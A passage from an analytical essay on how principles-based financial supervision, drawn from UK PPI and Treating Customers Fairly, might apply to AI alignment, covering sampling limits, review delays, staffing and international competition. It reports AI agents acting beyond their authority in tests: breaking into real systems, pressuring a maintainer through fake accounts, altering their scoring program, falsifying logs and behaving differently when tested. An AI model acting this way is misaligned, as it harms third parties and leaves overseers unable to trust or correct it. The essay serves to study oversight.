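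AI developers have no such simple remedy. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, found that models it was testing had acted against real people. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. Hardly anyone would defend what the model did, yet developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

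The third assumption is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have unrestricted access to their own models. This still seems right, but developers are not always best at finding their own faults, and an outsider can improve their checks just by asking to see the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. It found a fourth in August only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

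Developers' incentives also conflict with the public interest, as lenders' did when they earned commission on useless policies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone. AI is more promising than finance in one respect. Treating Customers Fairly (TCF) started slowly because managers sincerely believed they were already fair, whereas Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so a supervisor would not need four years to persuade him that there is a problem. But a developer that paused alone could still lose its position to its rivals.

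The fifth assumption, that regulators lack expertise, is weaker than it was in 2024. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems, and few other governments have comparable expertise.

Much depends on the sixth assumption, that regulators can judge a safety practice more easily than they can write a rule for one. The British record gives it limited support. The firms Gilad studied said the FSA had accepted that they had "embedded" TCF, but many were selling payment protection insurance (PPI) at the time. The FSA had judged their management processes without discovering how badly customers were doing. A regulator of AI could make the same mistake with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

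But if supervisors can't judge alignment, they can't write good detailed rules about it either. The alternative would be blunter rules that officials could check without judging alignment, such as the limits on developers' computing power that Schuett and colleagues mention.

Finally, Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires because they are few and rich. They can afford lawyers, but British banks could too and still misjudged what fairness required of them when they sold PPI. A developer with large financial commitments also has a strong reason to fight an unexpected restriction, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

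### Harm that nobody reports

By May 2011 customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints about PPI. Many victims never complained, but the FSA could also look at how many claims an insurer had rejected. A misaligned AI system may not leave such evidence until it does serious damage.

Rare failures are particularly hard to find by sampling. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks, a supervisor who checks 2,000 tasks chosen at random will find no such case about 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, she would have to check about 300,000. If users give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do something seriously wrong about ten times a day. In insurance, some of the people affected would notice and complain, which would save the supervisor much of the search.

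AI models also often detect when they are being tested, which makes good results weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The best reply is that AI systems can leave far better records than salespeople do. No bank in 2005 could have searched every conversation between its staff and its borrowers, but Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding its fourth incident. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

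However, one of those four incidents dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Records can also be false. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

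A supervisor could require the logs to be kept in a separate system that the agent cannot alter, but somebody would still have to interpret them. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What a refund cannot repair

The FSA and the ombudsman acted on PPI years too late for many customers, but firms still repaid about £38 billion. Late supervision is tolerable when money can repair most of the harm, but no compensation scheme could do that if an AI system helped to cause a large number of deaths.

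A supervisor would therefore have to restrict some systems before they had harmed anyone, on weaker evidence than the FCA usually has, and some of those systems would have turned out to be harmless. The FCA acted on similar grounds when it restricted a fund manager that could not show it was giving investors fair value. But a mistaken restriction on a frontier developer could cost billions and would meet much stronger resistance.

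One reply is that most misalignment will be minor at first, like the coding agent's use of stray passwords, and that supervisors and developers can learn from it. This is true if serious failures resemble minor ones, but not if a more capable system would behave well until it had a chance to do something irreversible.

Some financial regulation deals with harm that is hard to reverse. After 2008, regulators made banks hold larger capital buffers and ran stress tests to check whether they could survive a crisis. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses to frontier AI, especially for risks that build up inside several developers at once. This approach is probably a better model for catastrophic risks than the Consumer Duty, which relies on firms noticing poor outcomes and correcting them.

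Prudential supervisors can hesitate too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An official who could halt a training run might likewise never find the evidence strong enough to act.

### Agreeing on the aim

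The New Zealand survey found that ordinary people largely agree about clear cases of unfairness, though they disagree about sales bonuses. Experts disagree more deeply about alignment, because they have not settled whose aims an AI system should serve. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it is given, which leaves open whose intentions count.

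Supervisors and developers can't resolve this by discussing the duty's purpose, because they disagree about what it is. The legislature would have to decide whose aims count.

It could also begin with limits, where there is more agreement. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code for its own models. Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four prohibitions: models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals they were not given, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models to resist shutdown. If two competitors can agree on that, a supervisor could probably work out what "stay within the limits" requires long before anyone settled what "serve the people they work for" means.

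### Keeping up with new models

The FSA spent most of the 2000s explaining what it meant by treating customers fairly, and parts of the Consumer Duty are still unclear more than three years after it took effect. Guidance on insurance policies can remain useful for years because the policies change slowly, but AI developers may replace a model within months.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, and a supervisor's only review team takes six months to examine each one.

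| Model | Released | Review finished | Delay | Newer models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months | 1 |
| 2 | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months | 2 |
| 3 | Month 8 | Month 18 | 10 months | 2 |
| 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 3 |

A second team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still finish six months after the release, when the next model had already been out for two months. The supervisor could avoid this only by starting earlier, working faster or making the developer wait.

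Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a version of the last option. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance what the reviewers must finish before the developer takes its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the two times don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The developer would then have reason to help the reviewers finish, but also to argue for an easier review.

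Speed matters less if the duty applies to the company as well as to each model. A developer that has learned to test its models on long tasks and to keep passwords away from its agents can do the same with the next model. TCF also aimed to change how firms worked, and a firm that had learned to check who could claim on one policy could check the next more quickly. The difficulty comes when a new kind of model fails in a way the old tests do not cover.

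### What an AI supervisor could do better

An AI supervisor would also have some advantages over the FCA. For example, there are few enough frontier developers that it could get to know them all.

But the number of companies that matter may grow. On AISI's tests of hacking ability, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once it is published, no supervisor can recall every copy, and the people running it may be anywhere, so supervision of the developer would have to work before publication.

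Evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI also have closer access to developers than FSA supervisors usually had, but the developers decide whether that continues. Before those arrangements began, Anthropic engaged METR to review part of its August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic, but a supervisor needs a right to see evidence, and that right must survive a change of management.

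The clearest advantage is that evaluators can repeat an experiment. The FSA could not rerun a sale with a younger customer to see whether the salesperson would behave differently. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, so a supervisor would have had grounds to question the whole industry, not just Anthropic.

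Anthropic did its own investigation of the same incident, so two teams can examine one event and compare their conclusions, as the Australian researchers did with nursing-home inspectors. If supervisors and developers did this routinely, they could learn how much they agree about alignment before anyone faced a penalty.

### Staff, pay and independence

Principles-based supervision needs officials who can argue with a firm's experts. After the run on Northern Rock, the FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%, according to Black. It also began interviewing candidates for senior posts at the firms it regulated, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people. The FSA did most of this after the damage was done, and it could recruit from a large financial industry that was shedding jobs. An AI supervisor would need its experts from the start, and would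 have to hire them from a small group whom developers pay much more.

Good staff also need time to correct their own mistakes. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident. It then tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was the responsible choice, but it would have been much more disruptive for a supervisor that had to approve models before release, because developers would have been waiting for its decisions.

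The supervisor might also become too close to the companies or too dependent on them. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory will not regulate them, but ministers who value such help may be slower to support a regulator that restricts those companies.

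Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The American aviation regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays the people who examine it. A compulsory levy would work similarly and could pay for higher salaries. It would not stop officials from hoping for a job with a developer, so the supervisor would probably also need rules on how soon after leaving they could take one.

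### Competition between countries

The FSA was most intrusive with retail firms, whose business could not easily move abroad. Frontier AI more closely resembles wholesale banking, which the FSA supervised lightly, because governments want to host the companies and fear losing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development.

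This pressure can weaken a supervisor without changing its legal powers. Black describes what Christine Parker calls the "compliance trap". When firms contest tough enforcement and politicians don't treat the law as morally serious, regulators avoid conflict by enforcing it more gently. An AI supervisor could fall into this trap if ministers said that each restriction helped a foreign rival.

Bank supervisors have partly dealt with the problem through the Basel Committee, in which authorities from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards that each then applies at home. Even enemies can accept inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could check compliance by counting missiles, but nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that it is aligned. An international AI agreement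 would therefore be easier to check if it covered computing power, security or incident reporting.

### Licences and lawsuits

British firms listen to the FCA's informal views partly because the regulator can restrict their business or withdraw their authorisation. An AI supervisor without such powers could only advise and publish, as METR does.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that AI developers could begin by signing a contract that gives an independent supervisor the power to stop them. Their precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Statutory supervision came later. However, a bank that left the clearing house lost a service it needed, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary scheme and carry on training models. Rosenbacke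 and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need legislation.

Most frontier developers are American, and principles-based regulation might work less well in American courts. Black's conditions for it include restrained litigation, mutual trust, clear goals, predictable enforcement and firms that want to do more than the minimum. The FSA had extensive enforcement powers, so the courts played little part. American courts play a large part in enforcing financial law, through public prosecutions and through class actions, in which one case covers many claimants.

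Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration tells its supervisor that an agent has been using passwords it finds in files. If customers could sue the developer for breach of the alignment duty, its lawyers might advise it to put as little as possible in writing. A jury might also decide that permission to read a file included permission to use the password in it, even though the supervisor had already told every developer that it did not.

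American law does not rule out principles-based regulation. Black notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, has long used this approach. It resisted a merger with the country's securities regulator partly because it expected to lose the approach. Congress could copy the FSA by barring private claims under the alignment duty, while leaving people free to sue under ordinary law when an AI system injures them. Developers could then speak more freely to their supervisor. But members of the public would have no direct way to challenge the supervisor's reading of the duty in court, even if the supervisor had become too sympathetic to the few companies it dealt with every day.
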